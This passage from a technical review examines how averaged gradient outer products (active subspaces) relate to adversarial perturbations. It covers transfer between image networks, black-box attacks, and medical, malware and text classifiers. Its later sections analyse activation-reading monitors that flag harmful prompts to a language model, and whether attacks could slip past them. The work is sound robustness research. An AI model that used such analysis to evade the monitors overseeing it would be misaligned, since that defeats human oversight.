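| Network attacked | ResNet-20 vector | ResNet-44 vector | ResNet-56 vector | ResNet-110 vector | VGG-19 vector |
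|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.4 | 87.7 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-44 | 84.8 | 92.3 | 87.0 | 85.4 | 83.4 |
| ResNet-56 | 83.6 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 87.4 | 84.4 |
| ResNet-110 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 74.2 | 92.8 | 77.3 |
| VGG-19 | 53.6 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 66.3 | 80.0 |

The vectors fool their own networks on 80 to 93 percent of images and the other networks on 54 to 88 percent. Transfer is weakest from the ResNets to VGG-19, at 54 to 66 percent. VGG-19's vector fools the ResNets on 77 to 84 percent of images, about the same share as for VGG-19 itself.

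A difference in margins can explain this asymmetry, but the angle between the two directions cannot, because it is the same whichever network comes first. Suppose the gradients of two linear classifiers have a cosine of 0.6, and every input lies 0.5 from the first classifier's boundary and 0.8 from the second's. A step of length 1 along either gradient moves an input 0.6 towards the other classifier's boundary. That is enough to cross the first classifier's boundary but not the second's, so the direction found on the second classifier works on the first, but not the reverse.

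Cui and colleagues found that the fooling rates on ResNet-20, ResNet-44 and ResNet-56, averaged over the five vectors, all lie between 86 and 87 percent. VGG-19 has the lowest rate, although it has about as many layers as ResNet-20. These results give little support to their suggestion that simple networks such as ResNet-20 are less robust.

The paper doesn't give the length of these vectors. If it was 10, as in the paper's other CIFAR-10 results, a random vector would fool VGG-19 on about 17 percent of images, and the weakest ResNet vector fools it on three times as many. The paper reports no random-vector result for the ResNets, so VGG-19's vector may succeed on them partly because almost any perturbation of that length can fool them. The experiment also doesn't test whether the leading eigenvector transfers on its own, because each vector combines several eigenvectors.

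### What two models share around one input

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counted mutually perpendicular adversarial perturbations around single MNIST digits. The perturbations could have an L2 length of up to 5, more than half the length of a typical digit image. A fully connected network had an average of 44 per image, of which 25 also fooled a second, deeper one. In the same test with two convolutional networks, the first had an average of 15, of which 2 also fooled the second.

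These counts do not measure the dimension of an active subspace. The method computes one gradient at the input and constructs mutually perpendicular vectors that each have a positive cosine with it. If k such vectors each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, then kα² ≤ 1, because their squared cosines with any one vector add up to at most 1. To reach a flat boundary at distance m, a perturbation of length ε needs a cosine of at least m/ε with the gradient. At most (ε/m)² mutually perpendicular perturbations can therefore reach it, which is 25 for m = 1 and ε = 5. Two identical linear classifiers would share all 25, although each has a one-dimensional active subspace. Paiton and colleagues looked for the shortest perturbation each time, so their count for such a classifier would be one.

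The count of 25 shared directions is therefore evidence that the two networks' gradients point in similar directions and that a perturbation length of 5 is much more than most attacks need. There are fewer directions when the boundary is farther away and more when the perturbations may be longer, which is the reverse of the paper's explanation.

Perturbations from another of their methods, which searched only within the affine region around the input, rarely transferred. Between the fully connected networks, 17 percent did, compared with 94 percent for the gradient method. One likely reason is that a perturbation that barely crosses one network's boundary can fall short of the other's. Along the adversarial direction, an ordinary network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was typically 0.32 from the first. The gap was 0.63 if the second network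 was adversarially trained.

Some of what the models share comes directly from the data. Tramèr and colleagues found a direction without using any model, by taking the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7. They then moved each image a distance of 4 along it, towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98 to 39 percent for a linear classifier, from 99 to 43 percent for a fully connected network, and from almost 100 to 76 percent for a convolutional network.

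They also built a data set on which transfer fails. They gave two central pixels values of opposite sign in every 3 and of the same sign in every 7. A quadratic classifier can tell the digits apart by the product of the two values, but a linear one must use the rest of the image. Small perturbations still fooled each classifier, but those that worked on one did not work on the other. The leading eigenvectors of C would presumably include the two pixels for the quadratic classifier but not for the linear one, and each set would be correct for its own classifier.

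*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports cosines close to zero between the gradients of different ImageNet networks at the same image. The networks could still share an active subspace. Suppose every gradient has length one, and a tenth of its squared length lies along a direction s that is the same for all images and both networks. The rest points in an unrelated direction for each image and network. At any one image, the two networks' gradients then have a cosine of only about 0.1. But s is the top eigenvector of C for both networks, because the unrelated parts spread over thousands of small eigenvalues. It is unclear whether real networks behave like this, because neither Cui and colleagues nor Tramèr and colleagues measured the angles between the eigenvectors of different networks.

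### Searches guided by another model's gradients

An attacker who sees only a network's outputs must find a working perturbation by trial and error. If another model's gradients shorten the search, the two models probably share some structure. In *Subspace Attack*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) used AlexNet and four VGG networks as reference models for CIFAR-10, and three ResNets for ImageNet. The table compares their results with those of Bandits-TD, an existing search method that uses no reference models. The averages cover only successful attacks.

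| Network attacked | Mean queries, Bandits-TD | Mean queries, reference gradients | Failures, Bandits-TD | Failures, reference gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 713 | 392 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| GDAS (CIFAR-10) | 373 | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PyramidNet (CIFAR-10) | 1,160 | 555 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 887 | 462 | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| PNAS-Net (ImageNet) | 1,437 | 680 | 12.1% | 4.2% |
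| SENet (ImageNet) | 1,055 | 456 | 6.4% | 1.9% |

The reference gradients reduced the number of queries by between a third and somewhat more than half. The CIFAR-10 reference models were trained on only 2,000 images, none of which were in the attacked networks' training data, so shared training images cannot explain the reduction. Sharing training images does seem to help, however. In a simpler version of the attack on the Wide ResNet, the mean was 519 queries when the reference models were trained on those 2,000 images and 59 when they were trained on the same 50,000 images as the attacked network. The larger set presumably also made the reference models more accurate, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

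That simpler version, which searched only among the gradients of the five reference models, failed on 9.6 percent of images, against 1.2 percent for Bandits-TD. For some images, the perturbations that work seem to lie largely outside the span of those gradients. Yan and colleagues lowered the failure rate to 0.3 percent by switching off random units in the reference models. This produces a different gradient each time, so the search no longer stays within five dimensions.

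The published version of Yan and colleagues' paper adds a comparison between reference gradients fixed at the original image and gradients recomputed as the image changes. The recomputed gradients gave clearly lower failure rates. A shared active subspace is fixed in advance, so it would probably save fewer queries than the table suggests.

Liu and colleagues tested less closely related models and data. They computed the gradients of one reference network, DenseNet-121, at 9,000 images and used them to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs it. They then restricted the attack to patterns that the autoencoder can produce. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, the restricted attack needed fewer than 1,000 queries to reduce a ResNet-50's accuracy to 66 percent at an L2 perturbation length of 2, while the unrestricted attack needed about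 10,000. The restriction also reduced the median length of the perturbations eventually found from 2.64 to 0.82. The median fell less for a vision transformer on ImageNet, from 1.63 to 1.07, and least for a ResNet-34 on photographs of cars, from 2.94 to 2.51.

The choice of images for the reference gradients mattered less than one might expect. For a bird classifier trained from scratch, the median length was 1.81 without the autoencoder. With it, the median fell to about 0.6 using gradients taken at ImageNet photographs and to about 0.75 using gradients taken at pictures of faces. Since faces have little to do with bird species, the second drop suggests that much of the shared structure is common to photographs in general.

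One of their tests comes close to transferring an active subspace. They replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis of the same gradients, and the attack did about as badly as the unrestricted one. But they kept 9,024 components, and with one gradient per image, 9,000 images can supply at most 9,000, so the analysis would have discarded nothing. A search that draws evenly from all the components gives the weakest as much weight as the leading ones, so we can infer little from this failure about the first 50 or 500 eigenvectors.

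*QEBA* (2020) also builds its subspace from the principal components of a reference model's gradients, and it obtained a better result. *Back in Black* (2021), which compares attacks that need only a network's outputs, reports that estimating gradients within this subspace works better than estimating them in the full input space.

### A different sense of low rank

Besides a proof about single attack steps, Liu and colleagues offer measurements as evidence that adversarial perturbations have low rank. They appear to treat each colour channel of an image as a matrix and measure how much an attack changes its singular values, relative to their size. About 70 percent of the relative changes were close to zero for ImageNet, and about 80 percent for the bird photographs.

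Like the rank of a single perturbation, this measure does not show whether perturbations of different images share a few directions. Small changes in the singular values also don't imply a simple perturbation, since turning a picture upside down changes nearly every pixel but leaves all the singular values unchanged.

Random noise would probably produce a similar result. Noise with the same L2 norm as Liu and colleagues' median Carlini–Wagner perturbation, 2.27, changes each of the 150,528 pixel values by about 0.006. To first order, a singular value changes by uᵀEv, where E is the matrix of pixel changes and u and v are the corresponding unit singular vectors. For such noise, this change is also about 0.006. Singular values above 0.6 would therefore typically change by less than 1 percent, and the largest singular value of a 224 by 224 channel with an average brightness of 0.5 is at least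 112. Liu and colleagues report no measurements for random noise, so the 70 and 80 percent figures cannot be attributed to the attacks.

### Random and low-frequency subspaces

When a search within a subspace succeeds, it shows that the subspace contains some working perturbations, but many subspaces do. Yan and colleagues attacked the Wide ResNet within random subspaces of the 3,072-dimensional input space. Beyond 500 dimensions, the failure rate and the number of queries changed little, and with 2,000 dimensions the attack failed about as often as in the full space. This is unsurprising because a random subspace of 500 dimensions captures about 40 percent of the gradient's length.

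Smaller subspaces are more informative. Yan and colleagues compared the span of up to nine reference gradients with random subspaces of the same dimension. The reference gradients gave much lower failure rates and captured more of the attacked network's gradient. Nine random directions capture only 0.3 percent of that gradient's squared length on average. However, the reference gradients were taken at the image under attack, so the comparison does not test directions shared across images.

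Low-frequency patterns, which vary smoothly across an image, are a stronger baseline because networks trained on photographs may all be sensitive to them. The ImageNet results of Yan and colleagues include a rough comparison. Bandits-TD searched for perturbations at a resolution of 50 by 50 pixels and enlarged them before each query, which limited it to 7,500 dimensions of coarse patterns. Searching with the reference gradients still took about half as many queries, so their advantage does not come only from being coarse. However, the two searches had different numbers of dimensions.

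*QEBA* also tested a low-frequency subspace and one based on resizing images. Neither requires a reference model, yet *Back in Black* reports that both improve on the full space. An improvement over the full space is therefore weak evidence that two networks share an active subspace. The same doubt applies to the autoencoder of Liu and colleagues, because it enlarges a small array in several steps and may favour smooth patterns. They compare it with principal component analysis and the unrestricted attack, but not with low-frequency patterns.

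A more direct test, which needs no attack, is to measure what fraction of one network's squared gradient length is captured by another network's r leading eigenvectors. The average of this fraction over inputs, t, can then be compared with the average for r low-frequency patterns and with r/n, the average for a random subspace. The proof by Dohmatob and colleagues uses only this average, so their guarantee also holds for a subspace taken from another network, with t in place of s. For 50 eigenvectors on CIFAR-10, a random subspace gives t = 0.016. A measured t of 0.3 would be clear evidence of shared directions, but it would guarantee only that the subspace captures at least half of the gradient's length on at least 7 percent of inputs.

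## Studies of safety classifiers and of monitors built on averaged gradients

The experiments so far mostly use networks that label digits, clothing and everyday photographs. Errors can do more harm in classifiers that diagnose disease, read road signs, detect malware or harmful text, or monitor a language model's internal activations. Of these, only the activation monitors appear to have published active subspaces, in work that calls C the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. For medical images, there seems to be only general work such as that of Cui and colleagues. The studies of road signs and malware described below don't compute C either, and no active subspace is known for filters that read text directly, though one may exist. For the classifiers without a known active subspace, the closest evidence comes from other kinds of attack.

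### Medical images

In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) fine-tuned seven ImageNet-trained network designs for three diagnostic tasks. For each network and task, they built a universal perturbation by adding up fast-gradient-sign steps over the training images. They limited its L2 length to 4 percent of the average image's length, or 6 percent for retinal scans. For the skin photographs, this limit corresponds to a typical change of about 6.6 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the range of fooling rates over the seven networks.

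| Task | Classes | Universal perturbation | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 | 88–95% | 5–17% |
| Retinal scans | 4 | 50–73% | 0.2–1.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 49–82% | 2–7% |

The number of classes explains part of this pattern. With test classes of equal size, a vector that sends every input to one class would fool an accurate network on 75 percent of the retinal scans and 50 percent of the X-rays. Six of the seven networks come close to that rate on the scans, at 69 to 73 percent, and VGG-16 and VGG-19 are fooled on almost exactly 50 percent of the X-rays.

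The other five networks are at 68 to 82 percent on X-rays, so a single vector must push images of both classes across the boundary, which is impossible with a linear classifier. The logit difference may rise along the vector for healthy lungs and fall for pneumonia. Its mean slope could then be near zero while its mean squared slope is large. The loss would rise for both classes. The ratio (μᵀw₁)²/λ₁, used earlier to check whether one sign suits all inputs, would therefore wrongly indicate that no single sign does if f were the logit difference, but would be correct if f were the loss. Curvature could also produce the effect. Hirano and colleagues measured neither C nor curvature, so their results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

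An attacker may not need medical images. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, used 100,000 ordinary photographs to compute perturbations against the same medical networks. These fooled the Inception V3 network on about 80 percent of skin images and 50 percent of X-rays at a length of 4 percent, and on 40 to 60 percent of retinal scans at 8 percent. They suspected that this works because fine-tuning leaves a network similar to the one trained on photographs. Training from random weights weakened the effect but did not remove it.

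The vector computed from photographs made the network classify most X-rays as "normal", which explains the 50 percent figure. Perturbations computed from X-rays made the same network misclassify nearly all of them. Averaging gradients over a different kind of image from those being attacked can therefore give a useful direction but miss a better one.

### Traffic signs

The evidence on road signs is much weaker. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looked for a black or white rectangle that would fool a small traffic-sign network when placed at the same position on any sign. They tried many sizes and positions on three Street View images, one each of a stop, yield and merge sign. With the best sticker, the network's average confidence in the wrong labels was over 80 percent.

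That sticker's sides were 40 and 50 percent of the sign's size, so it covered about a fifth of the sign's area, too large to be a small perturbation. Etim and Szefer searched for it without gradients and chose it using the same three images on which they report results, so we don't know whether it would work on others.

Unlike a universal perturbation, a sticker also replaces the pixels underneath it. The change at each covered pixel is s − x, where s is the sticker's brightness and x is the sign's, so a black sticker changes a white area a lot and a dark area hardly at all. The quantity vᵀCv assumes that v is the same for every image. For a sticker, one would instead have to average the square of ∇f(x)ᵀ(s − x) over the images, taking the inner product over only the covered pixels.

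### Inputs that cannot change freely

Nearly any small change to a photograph gives another valid image, but a small change to a loan application or a computer program can make it invalid. Suppose a lender's classifier uses an applicant's card debt, other debt, and total debt, and the gradient of its score is (3, 1, −2) everywhere. The top eigenvector of C then points along (3, 1, −2), but no applicant can move in that direction because it raises both debts while lowering their total.

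A valid change has the form (a, b, a + b). To restrict C to such changes, take perpendicular unit vectors that span them, put these in the columns of a matrix N, and compute

C_N = NᵀCN.

If u is the top eigenvector of C_N, the steepest permitted direction is Nu. In the example this is (1, −1, 0)/√2, which moves debt from one category to the other without changing the total. The slope along it is 1.41, compared with 3.74 along the original eigenvector. A valid change therefore has to be 2.6 times as long to have the same effect, so the ordinary margin understates how robust this classifier is.

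If some features cannot change, C has to be restricted to the remaining features before its eigenvectors are computed. For example, suppose C = diag(9, 4, 1) and the first feature is fixed. The top eigenvector of C lies entirely along the first feature, so removing that feature afterward leaves the zero vector, whereas the top eigenvector of the restricted matrix lies along the second feature. One-sided limits are harder to handle. If a feature may rise but not fall, the sign of v matters, but vᵀCv is the same for v and −v. The best permitted direction is then no longer an eigenvector.

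Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, allow any differentiable constraints of the form g(x) ≤ b. To first order, an equality such as the debt total would require v to be perpendicular to the constraint's gradient, so N may vary from input to input. They search directly for a universal perturbation for inputs of one class at a time, without using C. An attack counts as a success only if the changed input gets the wrong label and breaks no constraint. On data that included loans, network traffic and industrial systems, their success rates were 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points above those of the strongest competing method. Some competing methods also handled constraints, so not all of this gain comes from respecting them.

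For malware, *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (2018) gives every feature a lower and an upper limit. These limits leave out most of the difficulty of modifying real programs. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) explains that there is no inverse map from features to programs, that an edited program must still work, and that a valid edit can change other features as a side effect.

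*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that training a malware classifier on unrealistic examples (perturbed feature vectors) gave no noticeable protection against an attack that modified actual programs, even with four times the budget. The realistic examples also lay in different directions from the unrealistic ones. A gradient matrix computed on raw malware features would probably describe the unrealistic directions.

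Text does not allow small changes. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Replacing one token with another moves the embedding by a fixed jump d, and the points between the two embeddings don't correspond to any text. We can still use C to score each permitted jump by dᵀCd. If C = diag(25, 1) and the only permitted jumps are (0.1, 2) and (0.2, −1), their scores are 4.25 and 2. The jump with the higher score is almost entirely along the second, flatter direction, because neither jump goes far along the steep one. The jumps may also be too long for a first-order estimate to be accurate.

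### Averaged gradients and learned weights

In the literature on AGOP, f is usually the output of a trained predictor, and its inputs may be the activations at a hidden layer instead of pixels. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that, for a layer with weight matrix W in a trained network, WᵀW is highly correlated with the AGOP taken with respect to that layer's input.

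They call this the neural feature ansatz. *K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) describes it as supported by experiments and motivated by theory, while *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) calls it proved for fully connected networks.

Part of the resemblance follows from the chain rule. Write the network from this layer on as f(h) = g(Wh), where h is the layer's input. Then ∇f = Wᵀ∇g, and

C = Wᵀ E[∇g ∇gᵀ] W.

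If the matrix in the middle is a multiple of the identity, C is proportional to WᵀW. Otherwise, the directions in C are still combinations of the rows of W, but their ranking can change. Even highly correlated matrices can rank directions differently. For example, diag(1, 0.9) and diag(0.9, 1) have a correlation of 0.99, yet their top eigenvectors are perpendicular. Attack directions inferred from the weights therefore need checking against actual gradients.

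### Monitors that read a language model's activations

A recursive feature machine uses the average gradient outer product (AGOP) to learn features without a neural network. It first fits a kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from its distances to the training points. It then computes the AGOP of the fitted function, uses it to stretch distances along the directions in which the function changes most, and refits the regression with the new distances.

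Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, build monitors this way. They run labelled prompts through a language model and record every layer's activations at the last token. At each layer they fit a recursive feature machine to predict the label (for example, "harmful" or "harmless") and keep the leading eigenvectors of its AGOP. A final predictor combines the activations' components along these eigenvectors across all layers. The method can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts.

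The leading eigenvectors at a layer span the active subspace of that layer's predictor. The finished monitor receives only the activations' components along these eigenvectors, so any change to the activations that alters its output must change at least one of those components. The map is therefore complete by construction for changes made directly to activations, which no study has shown for an image classifier. But an outside attacker controls the text, which changes every layer at once in ways that these eigenvectors don't describe.

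The table compares monitors on Llama-3.1-8B. The monitors in the first two result columns combine the layers with the same linear method and differ only in how their directions were found. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are true cases with the share of true cases that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

| Benchmark | What it detects | F1, AGOP directions | F1, linear regression directions | F1, GPT-4o as judge |
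|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Invented facts | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.661 |
| FAVA | Invented facts | 0.652 | 0.620 | 0.660 |
| HaluEval-Wild | Six kinds of risky query | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.404 |
| AgentHarm | Harmful requests | 0.815 | 0.798 | 0.127 |
| ToxicChat | Toxic prompts | 0.645 | 0.687 | 0.544 |
| TruthGen | Untruthful answers | 0.890 | 0.884 | 0.899 |

The monitors mostly do far better than prompting GPT-4o, though that is now an old model. The choice of directions matters much less. AGOP beats linear regression by at most 0.03 and loses by 0.04 on ToxicChat. On FAVA, the difference between the two is smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. Most of the information these monitors use seems to be available to a linear probe. Other combinations did better on some benchmarks, but picking the best of several after the test overstates the method's performance.

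The later study *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) includes the control that this comparison lacks, a random direction. It tested how well the component along a single direction in each layer identified a concept, using 11 concepts in four language models, with at most 100 test prompts each. Accuracy averaged over layers was 93 to 97 percent for the top AGOP direction and 66 to 68 percent for a random Gaussian direction, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

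At the best layer, however, the random direction reached 87 to 95 percent, against 98 to 99 for AGOP. Some of the concepts, such as requests for C++ and Python code, are easy to tell apart, and trying many layers gives a random direction many chances to score well. High accuracy at one chosen layer is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents the concept. The gap of 27 to 30 points across all layers is much better evidence.

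All these figures measure detection on ordinary test data. Neither study reports a fooling rate for perturbations along the eigenvectors, so the only published active subspaces of safety monitors have not been tested as maps of the input directions that attacks exploit.

### Features a model relies on and directions in which it is fragile

Researchers who build monitors interpret a large eigenvalue as evidence of an important feature, while those who study attacks interpret it as a weakness. These interpretations can conflict because the eigenvalue doesn't measure how much the inputs vary along the corresponding eigenvector.

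Suppose f has slope 1 along direction a and slope 3 along direction b, and the inputs have a standard deviation of 10 along a and 0.1 along b. The eigenvalues of C are 1 for a and 9 for b, so b ranks first. But differences between inputs typically change f by about 10 along a and only 0.3 along b. The model therefore relies almost entirely on a, even though a small step along b changes f three times as much as an equal step along a. Multiplying each eigenvalue by the variance of the inputs along its eigenvector gives 100 for a and 0.09 for b, which is a better measure of reliance. Jetley and colleagues found that the directions image networks rely on overlap a good deal with the directions attackers exploit, but this overlap doesn't follow from C.

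Katakam's study, from May 2026, tests the first reading. It uses only the diagonal of the AGOP, the mean squared slope for each pixel, as a map of the pixels that matter. A second version multiplies the gradient at the individual image by the square root of this diagonal. The main comparison is with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a black image to the actual image. Three tasks use 8 by 8 images in which a four-pixel shape determines the label, so the correct pixels are known. The fourth applies a larger network, ResNet-18, to rendered scenes with several objects. The scores measure the overlap between the map and the correct pixels.

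| Task | AGOP diagonal | Diagonal and gradient | Integrated gradients | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position, shape brighter | 0.235 | 0.314 | 0.218 | 0.059 |
| Fixed position, shape multiplies background | 0.337 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| Shape moves and turns | 0.080 | 0.233 | 0.540 | 0.061 |
| Rendered scenes | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.130 |

The averaged map works when the shape stays in one place but is nearly useless when the shape moves, for the same reason that a shared active subspace fails when each input has its own direction. On the rendered scenes, integrated gradients scored below the random map, so beating it does little to support Katakam's conclusion that the advantage carries over to them. The combined version scored about the same as random, and an older method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image scored higher than all of them, at 0.179.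 The brightest pixel of the AGOP map did not fall on a relevant object in any of the 500 scenes.

In another task, the label depended on whether two features differed (XOR), and no method had a good overlap score. Katakam attributes this to the gradients cancelling on average. Cancellation can't explain the AGOP diagonal's poor score, because the diagonal averages squared gradients. If f = x₁x₂ and each input is 1 or −1 at random, the mean gradient is zero but the mean squared slope along each input is 1. The brightest pixel of the AGOP map fell on the shape about half the time, more often than for any other method. The reported overlaps are negative, which an ordinary overlap ratio can't be, so I would not read much into them.

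### When a fitted model's gradients miss the task

A monitor's AGOP describes the fitted function, which may differ from the task the monitor was meant to learn. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, first posted in May 2026) proves how large the difference can be in a simple case. The inputs have d independent Gaussian coordinates, and the label is a quadratic function of a few fixed directions. The AGOP of the true function contains exactly those directions. The paper then fits the label by kernel ridge regression, the method inside a recursive feature machine, with a kernel that can represent only quadratics.

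The share of the fitted function's AGOP that lies on the true directions tends to zero if the number of training examples n grows more slowly than d² by at least some fixed power of d. Averaging more gradients doesn't help, because the theorem already uses the exact average over all inputs and the error is in the fitted function itself.

A quadratic in d variables has about d²/2 coefficients, and the training data adds noise to each one. Up to scale, the squared noise adds up to about d²/(2n), while the squared true signal is about 1. With d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the squared noise totals about 50, so the true directions account for only about 2 percent of the eigenvalue sum.

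This result is less damaging than it sounds for an active subspace, which keeps only the leading eigenvectors. In the example, the noise is spread over about a thousand eigenvalues. If there is one true direction and the ridge penalty is very strong, the largest noise eigenvalue is about a fifth of the true one, by a rough calculation. The top eigenvector would then be nearly right, despite its 2 percent share. Dandi and colleagues show that a related method, which keeps only the leading eigenvectors of a label-weighted average, recovers the true directions once n is well above d log d. Their theorem about AGOP covers only the share, so it doesn't rule out the same recovery with AGOP.

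The two readings of C also lead to different conclusions here. The fitted function is sensitive to the noise directions, so its AGOP correctly describes that function's weaknesses even when it is a poor guide to the task.

Activation monitors are trained on few examples relative to the dimension of their inputs. The activations of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, and a quadratic in that many variables has about 8.4 million coefficients, far more than the number of prompts in any of these benchmarks. The theorem doesn't apply directly to these monitors, because activations aren't Gaussian and the monitors use a different kernel. Concepts that a linear probe can detect also need far fewer examples, and the small gap between AGOP and linear regression suggests that a linear probe can detect many of these concepts. The risk is greater for a concept that depends on combinations of features. Noisy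 or uneven labels may add to this risk, since Pasternak found that recursive feature machines performed much worse than neural networks on arithmetic tasks with such labels.

Fitting a separate monitor to each half of the labelled prompts can reveal the problem. The two monitors would have different noise, so their averaged gradients should agree only on directions that the data support. Averaging a single monitor's gradients over each half would not reveal the problem, because the two averages would agree on that monitor's noise directions as well.
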